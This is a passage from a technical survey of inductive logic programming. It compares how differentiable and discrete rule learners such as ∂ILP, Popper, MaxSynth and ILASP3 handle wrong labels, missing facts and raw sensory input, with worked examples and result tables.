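The paper reports no experiments. It shows that one notation can express many existing methods, but not that gradient descent would find good rules in that notation, which has been the hard part for every system so far.

### What the direction of reasoning changes

Suppose a knowledge base contains 100 people and someone asks whether Rick is Morty's ancestor. ∂ILP computes values for all 10,000 possible ancestor statements at every step. This is wasteful for one question but convenient during training, when there are many examples to check, because the same computation also gives the other 9,999 answers. A backward chainer has to start again for each question, but in ordinary logic it considers only goals that could help answer that question.

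Soft unification removes much of that advantage, as seen in the NTP's huge searches. Neural-LP and DRUM are somewhere in between. They start from one person, as a backward chainer would, but score all possible answers together without building individual proofs.

Recursion is easier to handle with forward reasoning. Each step of ∂ILP uses the values from the previous step, so it doesn't need the cycle check that prevented the NTP from using the even-number program. But it does need to run for enough steps: proving that 20 is even with that program takes eleven steps, and a network that stops after six will get the answer wrong even if it has learned the right rules.

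Predictions are easier to explain with backward chaining than with forward chaining. The NTP's score comes from a single best proof, which it can print. ∂ILP's score of 0.70 for Rick and Morty blends the results of hundreds of programs, so a person who wants a proof has to extract a program and run it, or trace the calculation back to the facts.

Forward chaining may not be the reason ∂ILP learned recursive programs while the NTP often missed even simple rules, because the two systems also differ in how they combine scores and in whether symbols can match approximately. Combining scores with a minimum instead of a product reduced ∂ILP's success on grandparent from 96.5% to 61%, even though it still reasoned forwards.

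## How discrete rule learners handle wrong labels

Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues (2024) write in *Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data* that most discrete ILP systems can learn from noisy data. They call the criticism that these systems cannot do so "unfounded", though it is a common argument for ∂ILP. Evans and Grefenstette, for example, wrote that if any examples are mislabelled, traditional systems "will not be able to learn the intended rule".

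Discrete learners from the 1990s tolerated some wrong labels, but they struggled with recursive rules and didn't invent predicates. Many later learners could learn recursive rules, and some could invent predicates, but they accepted only programs that fit every example. ∂ILP was unusual in 2017 because it could do all three: tolerate wrong labels, learn recursive rules and invent predicates, although only for small programs.

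### How one wrong label misleads an exact learner

In Popper, a discrete learner that Cropper and Morel introduced in 2021, a solver proposes a program and Prolog tests it on the examples. If the program misses a positive example, Popper discards all its more specific versions, and if it covers a negative example, Popper discards all its more general ones.

This reasoning is safe only if the labels are right. Wahlig (2021), in *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures*, gives an example in which Popper has to learn which trains are eastbound. The correct rule is

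```
eastbound(A) :- has_car(A, B), short(B), two_wheels(B).
```

Suppose someone has wrongly labelled one train as eastbound, and its only car is long. Popper first tries the correct rule without its last condition. That shorter rule does not cover the mislabelled train, so Popper discards every more specific version of it, including the correct rule.

In other cases, an exact learner keeps the correct rule but adds a special case. In another of Wahlig's examples, "has a car with two wheels" is correct, but one westbound train with a short, three-wheeled car has the wrong label. To fit every label, the learner can keep the correct rule and add a second one just for that train:

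```
eastbound(A) :- has_car(A, B), three_wheels(B), short(B).
```

The wrong label increases the program's size from three to seven, counting each head and each condition as one. The second rule will also misclassify other trains.

Wahlig tested Popper on two train problems with 50 positive and 50 negative examples. With correct labels, it learned both rules perfectly. With 5% of the labels wrong, it found no program that fit and returned nothing, which Wahlig scored as 50% accuracy.

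Popper does poorly with wrong labels partly because it returns only programs that fit the examples perfectly. Wahlig modified it to keep the most accurate program it had tested and return that if nothing fit perfectly. With 10% of the labels wrong, the modified version scored at least 96% on eight of nine list-processing tasks, several of them recursive.

### Scoring rules instead of rejecting them

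Discrete learners have long used scores that allow some errors. FOIL, which Quinlan published in 1990, builds a rule by repeatedly adding the condition with the highest information gain:

```
gain = t × [ log2(p1 / (p1 + n1)) - log2(p0 / (p0 + n0)) ]
```

Here p0 and n0 are the numbers of positive and negative examples that the rule covers before the condition is added, p1 and n1 are the numbers afterwards, and t is the number of positives it covers both times. (FOIL counts ways of filling in the variables, which can exceed the number of examples.) Suppose a rule covers 50 positives and 50 negatives. A condition that keeps 45 positives and 5 negatives has a gain of 38, while one that keeps 20 positives and no negatives has a gain of 20. FOIL chooses the first condition, even though the rule still covers 5 negatives.

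Progol, which Muggleton published in 1995, also penalises long rules:

```
compression = p - n - c - h
```

Progol scores a rule as p − n − c − h, where p and n are the numbers of positives and negatives it covers, c is its number of conditions, and h estimates how many more conditions it needs. A finished rule with two conditions that covers 45 positives and 5 negatives scores 38. A finished rule with three conditions that covers only one mislabelled train scores −2, so it isn't worth adding. Progol's successor, Aleph, offers 13 cost functions (Hocquette and Cropper, 2026, *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming*).

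These systems choose one rule at a time, so they can miss the best overall program. This is a particular problem for recursion, because a recursive rule may cover no examples until the learner has also found the rule that ends the recursion.

ILASP3 scores whole programs instead. Law, Russo and Broda (2018), in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*, give each example a penalty, which a program H pays if it gets that example wrong:

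```
score(H) = size(H) + sum of the penalties of the examples H gets wrong
```

ILASP3 finds a program with the lowest possible score. The program must get any example with an infinite penalty right, so a user can mark some labels as certain and others as doubtful. Penalties can also protect rare examples. In one task about people meeting in a video, only 22 of 24,530 examples involved a change in who was meeting. Law and colleagues gave each of these a penalty of 100, since ILASP3 would otherwise probably have treated them as noise and learned nothing.

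In a test on travel preferences, ILASP3 averaged over 90% accuracy with 20% of the labels wrong, and took about a minute to learn from 200 examples. With 40% wrong, it averaged just under 80%, so the program it learned was more accurate than its training labels. Law and colleagues also compared ILASP3 with several other systems, including ∂ILP.

Finding the best program can take longer than settling for a good one. On the video task, ILASP3 took 576 seconds, while OLED, which doesn't guarantee the best program, took 107. ILASP3 had the higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, at 0.842 against 0.792. ILASP3 also has to list every allowed rule in advance, 3,370 in this case, which becomes impractical when rules can be long.

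### Noisy Popper's cautious pruning

Wahlig's own system, Noisy Popper, keeps Popper's process of elimination but uses the score

```
score(H) = true positives + true negatives - size(H)
```

It discards a program only when it can show that the program can't have the best score. Suppose a rule of size 3 covers two negative examples. Adding conditions can fix at most those two errors, so any more specific version with a size above 5 must score lower than the rule itself. In the first train example, the correct rule has a size of 4. It survives this test as long as the shorter rule covers at least one negative example. (The default settings also include some riskier pruning, so Noisy Popper can still miss the best program.)

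Noisy Popper scored 100% on both train problems when 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong. It was more accurate than the modified Popper on those problems, but the two were equally accurate on most list tasks.

However, Noisy Popper was up to about 20 times slower on the trains. With 20% of the labels wrong, it took 56 seconds to learn to compute a list's length, while the modified Popper took 2. Most of the delay came from pruning by size, which barely improved accuracy. Wahlig acknowledges that the system may be too slow to use in some cases.

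### Description length and MaxSynth

Hocquette and colleagues' system, MaxSynth, uses the principle of minimum description length (MDL). Imagine sending someone the labels of all the examples. You could send a program that predicts most of them, followed by a list of exceptions. MDL prefers the program that makes the whole message shortest. MaxSynth measures the length as

```
cost(h) = size(h) + fn(h) + fp(h)
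```

where fn is the number of positive examples that the program misses and fp is the number of negative examples that it covers. This ranks programs in the same order as Noisy Popper's score, because the score and the cost always add up to the number of examples.

Suppose 60 trains are labelled "eastbound" and 40 are labelled "westbound", but ten of the eastbound labels are wrong. The correct rule has size 4 and does not cover those ten trains. A learner could cover them by adding five special rules of size 4, each covering two trains.

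| Program | Size | Errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Correct rule and five special cases | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Empty program | 0 | 60 | 60 |

An exact learner must choose the program of size 24, the only one here without errors. MaxSynth chooses the correct rule, because a special rule of size 4 would have to fix more than four errors to be worth adding.

MaxSynth searches for the program with the lowest score, which is the program's size plus the number of examples it gets wrong. It first collects small programs that cover at least one positive example, even if they also cover negatives. A MaxSAT solver then finds the combination of these programs with the lowest score. Two recursive programs together can cover examples that neither covers alone, so MaxSynth tests each recursive program separately, as a complete program. If it has time to finish, it provably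 returns a program with the lowest score.

It also prunes without assuming the labels are right. For instance, if a program covers five positive examples, a more specific version with a size above 5 cannot be worth including. On one task based on Zendo, a game about guessing a secret rule, this pruning reduced the number of programs tested from 176,453 to 5,503.

The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled test data for some of the tasks, with MaxSynth's learning time where Hocquette and colleagues report it.

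| Task | Wrong labels | MaxSynth | Popper | Aleph | MaxSynth's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors | 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 s |
| | 20% | 100 | 59 | 50 | 66 s |
| Zendo, second task | 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 48 s |
| | 20% | 100 | 58 | 60 | 118 s |
| Dropping items from a list | 0% | 100 | 100 | 55 | 7 s |
| | 20% | 100 | 54 | 50 | – |
| Minimal decay, a simple game | 0% | 75 | 100 | 100 | 1 s |
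| | 20% | 58 | 68 | 73 | 2 s |

MaxSynth was significantly more accurate than Popper on 25 of the 42 tasks and significantly less accurate on 4. On rock, paper, scissors, it was still over 90% accurate with 30% of the labels wrong, while Popper and Aleph were below 55%. On most of the list tasks, MaxSynth reached the 20-minute limit, so it returned the best program it had found without proving that program was the best possible.

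The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of MDL over counting errors, because this version of Popper can return an incomplete program but not one that covers a negative example. With 10% of the labels wrong, it scored 52% on recognising lists of even numbers. Wahlig's modified Popper, which returned the most accurate program it had found, scored 100% on a similar task, though with different training examples.

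The minimal decay task shows how MDL can fail even when every label is right. The correct program has size 11 and makes no errors. MaxSynth instead returned a program of size 5 that missed two positive examples, because its size plus errors totalled 7. MDL counts a missed example the same way whether it is a real exception or a wrong label.

### Choosing what to minimise

Hocquette and Cropper followed this up in 2026 by testing seven cost functions in Popper on 25 domains and more than 1,000 tasks. They ran every search to completion, so differences between the results came from the cost functions rather than from a search that stopped early. On noisy data, three did best overall:

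```
Error:      fp + fn
ErrorSize:  fp + fn, with size used only to break ties
MDL:        fp + fn + size
```

In the example with ten wrong labels, ErrorSize would choose the program of size 24, just as an exact learner would. But on real data it did about as well as MDL or better. MDL was more accurate on five of the noisy datasets, including three about which chemicals cause cancer, while Error and ErrorSize were more accurate on four. ErrorSize may have done well on real data because limits on the allowed rules already prevent a program from memorising many wrong labels.

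Cost functions that put avoiding false positives above everything else did poorly on noisy data. An empty program has no false positives, so these functions always ranked it above any program that covered even one negative example. Learners using them learned nothing on two datasets.

MDL does badly when there are few positive examples. On data about a university department, ErrorSize learned a program of size 5 that covered five positive training examples and two negative ones. Under MDL, this program adds 7 to the cost and removes only 5, so the empty program has the lower cost. Wahlig's example with the special case, which has only four trains, has the same problem. The correct rule has a cost of 4, while the empty program has a cost of 3. In Hocquette and Cropper's study, MDL was significantly worse than the other cost functions with fewer than ten positive examples, but the best with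 more than 100.

Hillerström and Burghouts (2024), in *Towards Probabilistic Inductive Logic Programming with Neurosymbolic Inference and Relaxation*, raise the related objection that the best program can depend on the size of the dataset. If every train in the example appeared three times, the correct rule would score 34 and the program with special cases would still score 24. MaxSynth would then choose the special cases because they have the lower score. Hocquette and colleagues note that a user can weight errors and size differently, but someone then has to choose the weights.

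*Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) takes a Bayesian approach to this trade-off. Users can specify how much noise they expect, and the method reduces the effect of having many more examples of one kind than the other. It returns rules with probabilities. *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (2025) keeps MaxSynth's cost function and uses a language model to write the predicates that MaxSynth combines into rules.

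### When the facts are uncertain

The methods so far deal with wrong labels, but background facts can also be wrong. For example, a neural network that detects objects in a photograph might report a vehicle with confidence 0.9 and a bridge with confidence 0.4. Popper needs facts that are either true or false, so someone has to set a confidence threshold. A threshold of 0.5 would remove the bridge fact, and no rule about vehicles on bridges could then work for that image.

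Hillerström and Burghouts' system, Propper, keeps the confidences. It still searches through discrete programs, but it replaces Prolog's yes-or-no test with Scallop, a language for reasoning with probabilities. Scallop multiplies the confidences of a rule's conditions, and adds the results of different rules up to a maximum of 1. Take the rule

```
match(A) :- has_object(A, B), vehicle(B), is_on(B, C), bridge(C).
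```

If the image certainly contains object B, and the confidence that B is on C is 0.8, the rule's value is 1 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.29. This is low, but an image with no sign of a bridge would score much lower.

Propper can then choose the program with the lowest average logarithmic loss, the same kind of loss that the NTP and ∂ILP use in training. The search also allows some errors before it prunes. In the experiments, it discarded a program's more general versions only if the program covered more than 15% of the negative examples.

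Hillerström and Burghouts tested Propper on finding vehicles on bridges in satellite images, using at most eight positive and eight negative training images. Many of the negative images also contained vehicles and bridges, so detecting both objects was not enough to classify an image. On the hardest version of the task, which included wrong labels and many false detections, basic Popper and a graph neural network both scored zero. Noise-tolerant versions of Popper, including MaxSynth, scored very low, about the same as support vector machines, a standard statistical method. Every version of Propper did better. Most of the improvement came from keeping the confidences, and the new cost function made little difference. The test had only 11 positive images.

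The task was to find a person next to a car in everyday photographs. After training on 16 images, Propper reached an F1 score of 0.947, compared with 0.596 for Popper with MaxSynth's noise handling. In two of the five runs, Propper's program classified every test image correctly. But the rule it printed described a person *on* a car, perhaps because the two often overlap in a photograph.

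## Noise experiments comparing differentiable and discrete learners

Data can mislead a rule learner in several ways. A label can be wrong, as when someone records that Rick is not Morty's grandparent. A background fact can be false or missing. If nobody has recorded that Beth is Morty's parent, the correct rule can't derive that Rick is his grandparent. A rule can also have exceptions. Neighbouring countries usually lie in the same region, but Egypt and Israel don't.

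A learner often can't tell wrong labels, real exceptions and missing facts apart, because in each case a rule predicts one thing and the data contain another. But their effects differ. Wrong labels scattered at random tend to cancel out as the data grow, while real exceptions remain. One missing fact about Beth spoils every conclusion that passes through her. A learner that copes with wrong labels may therefore do badly with missing facts, and most of the published experiments test only wrong labels.

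### Wrong labels in ∂ILP

Evans and Grefenstette tested ∂ILP with wrong labels on six of their 20 small tasks. Before training, they picked a fixed share of the examples at random and switched each one from positive to negative or the reverse. These labels stayed wrong throughout training. They then measured the mean squared error on test data by averaging the squared difference between each true label (0 or 1) and ∂ILP's predicted value.

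| Wrong labels | Predecessor | Less than | Member of a list | Son | Connectedness | Undirected edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.065 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| 20% | 0.117 | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.171 | 0.079 | 0.007 |
| 30% | 0.425 | 0.071 | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.250 | 0.032 |
| 40% | 0.629 | 0.276 | 0.127 | 0.455 | 0.326 | 0.134 |
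| 90% | 0.727 | 0.753 | 0.182 | 0.504 | 0.833 | 0.499 |

A learner that always answered 0.5 would have an error of 0.25. With 20% of the labels wrong, ∂ILP did better than this baseline on all six tasks, so Evans and Grefenstette's claim of "reasonable performance" up to that level seems fair. With 30% wrong, it did worse than the baseline on two tasks and no better on a third. They also write that ∂ILP found a perfect answer on five of the six tasks with 10% of the labels wrong, which is true if an error of 0.005 counts as perfect.

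These errors measure predictions and don't show whether ∂ILP found the right rule. Its training loss grows without limit as it becomes more certain of an answer that contradicts the label, so with wrong labels it does best by keeping its values away from 0 and 1. If it gives every true statement 0.8 and every false one 0.2, its squared error is 0.04, although every answer is on the right side of 0.5. An error of 0.117 could come from values closer to 0.5 or from some wrong answers. Evans and Grefenstette plot how widely the weight was spread across rules at each noise level, but they don't report how often the printed program was correct.

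The six tasks were also easy for ∂ILP, which had solved each of them from all 200 random starts on error-free data. The noise test left out tasks like Fizz, where only 10% of starts succeeded, so it's unclear whether wrong labels make bad starts more common. "Son" was the only one of the six that used an invented predicate, and it had the highest error at every noise level from 10% to 25%. One task is weak evidence, but it is a reason to doubt that ∂ILP handles wrong labels as well when it must also invent a predicate.

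Evans and Grefenstette did not run a discrete learner on the noisy data. They write that a single wrong label sharply raises a traditional system's test error, but they ran Metagol, their discrete comparison, only on the error-free tasks. Metagol would presumably have failed on the noisy data because it searches for a program that fits every example, but other discrete learners allow errors.

Part of ∂ILP's tolerance of noise probably comes from its templates rather than from gradient descent. Its rules can't mention particular constants, and each program has only a few rules, so a program usually can't express "the normal rule, except for these three numbers". The ancestor example had 464 possible programs, and a discrete learner that picked the one with the fewest errors would have the same protection against memorising wrong labels.

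### ILASP3 on the same examples

Law and colleagues set out to refute the claim that discrete learners can't handle wrong labels. Evans and Grefenstette gave the training and test data for five of the six tasks, all except "son", to Law and colleagues, who ran ILASP3 on these data and compared its errors with those published for ∂ILP.

ILASP3 and ∂ILP had similar errors on most of the tasks when up to 40% of the labels were wrong. Law and colleagues argue that an ideal learner's error would stay close to zero until about half the labels are wrong, then jump to nearly 100%. ILASP3 roughly followed this pattern on every task but connectedness, although the jump came later on "predecessor". This suggests that ILASP3 had a much lower error than ∂ILP on "predecessor", where ∂ILP's error had already reached 0.425 with 30% of the labels wrong.

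The jump to 100% makes sense because when most labels are reversed, the data describe the opposite relation. Given mostly reversed examples of "less than", ILASP3 correctly learned "greater than or equal to". With 90% of the labels wrong, ∂ILP's error on "member" was only 0.182. Law and colleagues suggest that this was because ∂ILP couldn't express "not a member", which requires negation that its rules don't allow. This supports the suspicion that the templates also account for some of its tolerance at lower noise levels.

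ILASP3's developers also worried that the rules their system was allowed to learn might be so restricted that only accurate ones were possible. ILASP3 had done almost as well on travel preferences with 20% of the labels wrong as with 5%, so they raised the share to 40% to check that its accuracy would eventually fall, and it did.

The comparison wasn't equal in every respect, since the two systems chose from different sets of rules. Law and colleagues also adjusted ILASP3's penalties so that the rarer kind of example counted for more, while ∂ILP's loss has no such weights. With 10 positive examples and 90 negative ones, for instance, the penalty would be 90 for missing a positive and 10 for covering a negative. These penalties were deliberately large, so program size mattered much less than accuracy. Random starts matter only for ∂ILP, because ILASP3 always returns a program with the lowest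 possible score.

The error measure probably favours ∂ILP a little. ILASP3 answers yes or no, so each wrong answer adds 1 to the total before averaging, while ∂ILP can answer 0.5 and add only 0.25. If neither system had learned anything, ILASP3 would average an error of about 0.5 by guessing, and ∂ILP could average 0.25 by always answering 0.5.

This evidence is enough to reject the claim that discrete learners can't handle wrong labels. It doesn't show that either approach handles them better, because it covers only five easy tasks and compares predictions rather than recovered rules.

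In 2026, *ANDRE* still cited Evans and Grefenstette for the claim that discrete learners such as Metagol and Popper are sensitive to wrong labels, although *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* had stated a year earlier that most ILP approaches learn from noisy data.

### ANDRE with flipped labels

ANDRE's own noise test uses artificial data. Each example gives values between 0 and 1 for a set of possible conditions, called b1, b2 and so on, and a label that depends on a hidden program. There are no variables or relations, so this is a simpler kind of rule than "grandparent". The three hidden programs build on one another:

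```
R4:  (not b1 and b9)
R5:  R4  or  (b2 and not b8)
R6:  R5  or  (not b3 and b5 and not b7)
```

The test reversed between 5% and 45% of the labels and measured both prediction accuracy and whether the learner recovered the hidden program. The only baseline was DFORL, another differentiable rule learner.

| Program | Examples | Wrong labels | ANDRE's accuracy | DFORL's accuracy | ANDRE recovered the program |
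|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R4 | 200 | 10%, 20%, 25%, 30% | 86, 74, 71, 61 | 66, 61, 60, 58 | Up to 25% |
| R5 | 500 | 5%, 15%, 25%, 35%, 45% | 90, 82, 72, 55, 55 | 56, 54, 54, 51, 47 | Up to 25% |
| R6 | 1,000 | 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% | 82, 78, 76, 71, 67 | 49, 48, 48, 48, 48 | Up to 15% |

ANDRE recovered the program in 9 of the 14 settings, while DFORL did so in one, R4 with 10% of the labels wrong.

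The accuracies look worse than the recovery results, probably because the test labels contained errors too. On error-free data with 500 examples, ANDRE had an accuracy of 95% on a program of the same form as R5. If someone then reversed 15% of the test labels, the same answers would score

```
0.95 × 0.85  +  0.05 × 0.15  =  0.815
```

ANDRE scored 82%. With 25% wrong labels, the same calculation gives 72.5%, and ANDRE scored 72%. Up to that point, the noise seems to have barely harmed ANDRE's learning, and its accuracy fell mostly because correct answers were marked wrong. At 35%, the calculation gives 63.5%, but ANDRE scored only 55% and stopped recovering the program.

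The comparison with DFORL is less informative about noise. *ANDRE* attributes DFORL's poor results to its use of products to combine conditions, which it says makes DFORL collapse under moderate label noise. But DFORL also failed to recover either of the two larger programs in the version of the test with no reversed labels, even with up to 2,000 examples.

ANDRE's repeated restarts may also have helped, and its settings vary slightly between datasets. The results give only one success or failure for each noise level, so it is hard to know how often another run would succeed. The comparison did not include a discrete learner, though one could score every possible rule. There are only 19,683 of them, because a rule can include, negate or omit each of nine possible conditions.

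### Discarding candidates or reducing their weight

*Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* identifies discarding candidates as the step that makes a learner fragile. It compares two learners that start with the same candidates and work through a series of questions about whether a particular fact follows from a hidden program, seeing the label after each question. One learner discards a candidate as soon as it disagrees with a label, and when some of the labels were wrong, it lost the correct candidate in every run. The other multiplies a candidate's weight by a number below 1 each time it disagrees.

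Suppose each disagreement with a label halves a candidate's weight, and 10 of the first 100 labels are wrong. The correct candidate disagrees with those 10, and a rival disagrees with 30. The correct candidate then has 2²⁰ (about a million) times the rival's weight. A few wrong labels reduce its weight but don't rule it out.

This resembles what ∂ILP does when it shifts weight between programs, but it involves no gradients and no random starts. It also comes with a guarantee. Over T questions, the number of mistakes the learner should expect to make, beyond those of the best candidate, is at most

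```
sqrt( 0.35 × C × T )
```

Here C is the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates. One experiment used marriages between 15 families in Renaissance Florence, with rules about how an influence might spread from the Medici through those marriages. The 2⁴⁰ possible sets of rules implied only 4,104 different sets of facts, which gives a C of 12, so over 1,000 questions the learner should make at most about 65 more mistakes than the best candidate.

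The candidates here are sets of facts rather than sets of rules, so the guarantee covers predictions. Two sets of rules that imply the same facts count as one candidate, and the learner cannot choose between them.

The experiment suggests that how well a learner handles noise depends mainly on whether it discards candidates after an error or counts the error against them. Differentiable learners count errors automatically because their loss sums over examples, and ILASP3 and MaxSynth are designed to count them too.

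None of these studies compares Popper or MaxSynth with a differentiable learner. Hocquette and colleagues compared MaxSynth with other discrete systems, and ANDRE's noise test compared ANDRE with another differentiable learner. The 2018 comparison of ILASP3 and ∂ILP still seems to be the best direct evidence on how the two kinds of learner handle wrong labels.

### Missing and false facts

Large knowledge bases usually have a different problem. Many true facts are missing, and some recorded ones are wrong. In *RuDaS*, Cornelio and Thost (2019) built a tool that creates artificial knowledge bases from hidden rules, so that they could damage the data in controlled ways and compare the learned rules with the originals. They tested two discrete systems, FOIL and AMIE+, and two differentiable ones, Neural-LP and an NTP trained jointly with ComplEx. AMIE+ searches for rules that hold often in a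 large collection of facts.

Each knowledge base had three versions. The complete version contained every fact that the hidden rules implied. The incomplete version lacked 20% to 40% of those implied facts. The noisy version also lacked 15% or 30% of the facts that the rules needed as conditions, and irrelevant or false facts made up 20% or 30% of its data. Some of these added facts were false facts about the target relation, which amount to wrong positive labels, so the noisy version combines missing facts with wrong labels.

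To score a system, Cornelio and Thost took the rules it printed and applied them to undamaged facts by ordinary forward chaining. They then compared the results with what the hidden rules implied:

```
H-score = facts that both sets of rules derive
          / facts that either set of rules derives
```

If the hidden rules derive 10 facts, and the learned rules derive 8 of those plus 8 false ones, the H-score is 8/18, or 0.44. This test is stricter for an NTP than the usual one because it evaluates only the printed rules and gives no credit for predictions that come from approximate matches between symbols.

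| System | Complete | Incomplete | Incomplete and noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOIL | 0.405 | 0.192 | 0.085 |
| AMIE+ | 0.202 | 0.210 | 0.208 |
| Neural-LP | 0.063 | 0.069 | 0.065 |
| NTP | 0.048 | 0.062 | 0.057 |

Each number is an average over 48 datasets. FOIL lost almost four fifths of its score as the data got worse, while AMIE+'s score barely changed. FOIL's drop is understandable, since it treats every missing fact as false.

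Cornelio and Thost describe Neural-LP and the NTP as robust to noise and missing data because their scores hardly changed, but those scores were already so low that they had little room to fall. Even on the noisy data, FOIL scored higher than both. AMIE+, a discrete system, best combined accuracy with stability.

None of this would have shown up in a test on one small, complete dataset. Cornelio and Thost included a version of the even-number task, and FOIL and the NTP both scored a perfect 1.0 on it.

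Ordinary accuracy can be misleading because most possible facts are false, so a system can get nearly all of them right while learning almost nothing. On a separate set of 120 damaged datasets, Neural-LP had an accuracy of 98.5% and the NTP had 92.2%, but their H-scores were 0.10 and 0.07, compared with 0.15 for FOIL and 0.23 for AMIE+.

The systems also made different kinds of errors. About 60% of the facts that FOIL's rules derived were correct, but the rules derived only 23% of the facts they should have. AMIE+'s rules derived 73% of those facts, and 30% of everything they derived was correct. The NTP's rules derived 39%, and 10% of everything they derived was correct. Cornelio and Thost write that the rules from Neural-LP and the NTP produce most of the positive examples, but by their figures, these rules derived only 24% and 39% of them, respectively.

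They also compared the rules directly, pairing each hidden rule with the most similar learned one and scoring how many predicates and variables agreed. AMIE+ scored 0.34, FOIL 0.27, Neural-LP 0.19 and the NTP 0.18. The ranking was the same when they compared the facts the rules implied.

Some of the conditions favoured the NTP. Unlike the other systems, it received all the rule templates it needed. For each system that attaches confidences to its rules, Cornelio and Thost also searched for the cut-off that worked best across all the datasets. The best cut-off for the NTP was 0, which keeps every rule it printed, so its confidences evidently did little to separate good rules from bad ones.

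The differentiable systems had other disadvantages. Many of the hidden rules weren't chains, the only kind that Neural-LP can express, which explains part of its low score. Cornelio and Thost used one configuration per system and mainly wanted to show that benchmarks should be more varied. They tested the 2017 NTP without the later fixes to its training, and they didn't include ∂ILP or any discrete learner designed to minimise errors over whole programs. Their results reflect poorly on the original NTP, but they don't show how newer systems of either kind would compare.

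### Rules that hold most of the time

For backward chaining, the clearest evidence on exceptions comes from another of de Jong and Sha's planted-rule experiments. They made the rule's conclusion true in only 90%, 80% or 70% of the cases where its conditions held. The table gives rule recall for the original NTP and for their repaired version, which trains on the top two proofs of each type.

| The rule holds in | Original, one condition | Repaired, one condition | Original, two conditions | Repaired, two conditions |
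|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of cases | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| 80% | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.34 |

The repaired NTP coped well until the rule failed in more than about a fifth of cases. The rise from 0.92 to 0.96 doesn't mean that a few exceptions help, since it amounts to two runs out of fifty. The original NTP was much more fragile. With one condition, its recall fell by more than two thirds once the rule held in only 80% of cases. (The 0.62 in the first row also shows how much luck matters, because another set of runs with the same settings gave 0.48.)

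The models' predictions worsened less than their ability to find the rule. With two conditions, the repaired NTP's ROC-AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.82 as the rule weakened from 100% to 70%, while recall dropped by almost two thirds. The original NTP still had a ROC-AUC of 0.74 at 70%, although it almost never found the rule.

Both versions again had the correct template. De Jong and Sha did not run a discrete learner, but a rough calculation suggests how one might have done. With two conditions there were 400 constants, and each predicate was true for about half of them, so about 100 satisfied both q and r. If the rule p(X) :- q(X), r(X) holds in 70% of cases, p is true for about 70 of those 100. If r is replaced with an unrelated predicate s, half of the constants with q and s also have r, so p is true for about 60 out of 100. Random variation in each of these counts is about 5, so a learner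 that only counted successes would sometimes choose the wrong rule.

At 80%, the expected counts are 80 and 65, so a counting learner should rarely err, but the repaired NTP missed the rule in 18% of runs. The steep drop at 70% is therefore partly due to a weak signal that would hinder any learner, but the failures at 80% look more like a problem with the NTP's training.

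## Learning rules from raw sequences and images

The learners described so far started from symbols, even when labels were wrong or facts were missing. Someone had already decided that the data contained people such as Rick and Beth and a relation called "parent". A heart trace or a photograph is a string or grid of numbers. A sequence model can take those numbers directly, but a rule learner needs something to turn them into facts first.

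### ∂ILP with a digit classifier

Evans and Grefenstette fed the output of an image classifier into ∂ILP. They trained the classifier on MNIST, a standard collection of labelled handwritten digits, and then froze its weights. The classifier outputs a probability for each digit, which ∂ILP uses as the starting value of a fact. For instance, an image of a 2 might give image(2) a value of 0.8, and image(4) and image(5) 0.1 each.

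They tried ten tasks this way. In one, the system sees two images, and the label records only whether the left number is less than the right one. ∂ILP found this program, among others:

```
target :- image2(X), pred1(X).
pred1(X) :- image1(Y), pred2(Y, X).
pred2(X, Y) :- succ(X, Y).
pred2(X, Y) :- pred2(Z, Y), pred2(X, Z).
```

Here image1 is the left image and image2 is the right one. The invented predicate pred2 means "less than", and pred1 holds for any number greater than the left digit. If the classifier assigns 0.8 to the correct left digit and 0.9 to the correct right digit, one pass through the rules gives the target a value of 0.72.

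Evans and Grefenstette then removed some pairs of numbers from training, so that the system might never see any 2 next to any 4. They counted a run as successful if it got 96% of the test pairs right, since the classifier reads one digit correctly 98% of the time and has to read two. A small neural network that received the same classifier outputs did worse and worse as they removed more pairs. ∂ILP still performed well with 70% of the pairs missing, because its last rule derives 2 < 4 from 2 < 3 and 3 < 4. Some of its runs failed however much data they had, because of bad random initial weights.

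### Label leakage

The classifier had learned from images that people had labelled 0 to 9, so the rule learner received the ten symbols it needed, already matched to images. In *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs*, Gao, Inoue and colleagues (2025) call this label leakage, meaning that the symbols a system is supposed to discover enter through its training. Propper depends on labels in the same way, because its detectors already recognise vehicles and bridges.

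Using labels is fine when good ones exist. But if nobody knows which patterns in a heart trace matter, there are no labels to train a classifier on.

### How NeurRL turns a sequence into facts

Gao and colleagues built NeurRL (Neural Rule Learner) to work without such labels. It learns rules for when a sequence of measurements belongs to a chosen class, and the only labels it uses are those for the class.

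The method first slides a short window along the sequence, one point at a time. For example, a window of 5 points splits a sequence of 96 points into 92 overlapping subsequences. An autoencoder, a network trained to encode its input and then reconstruct it, turns each subsequence into a vector called an embedding.

NeurRL then groups similar embeddings. Ordinary k-means clustering assigns each vector to the nearest of K centres, and gradients can't pass through that all-or-nothing choice. NeurRL gives each vector a share in every cluster instead:

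```
share of cluster k = exp(-α × distance to centre k)
                     / sum of the same over all centres
```

With α at 1,000, nearly all of the share goes to the nearest centre, but the formula is still differentiable.

Each cluster becomes a predicate, such as pattern2. To record where patterns occur, NeurRL divides the sequence into regions, usually about ten, and assigns each subsequence to the region in which it starts. It adds up each cluster's shares within a region and applies a softmax to the totals. Five clusters and ten regions give 50 values, one for each possible fact of the form "pattern i occurs in region j".

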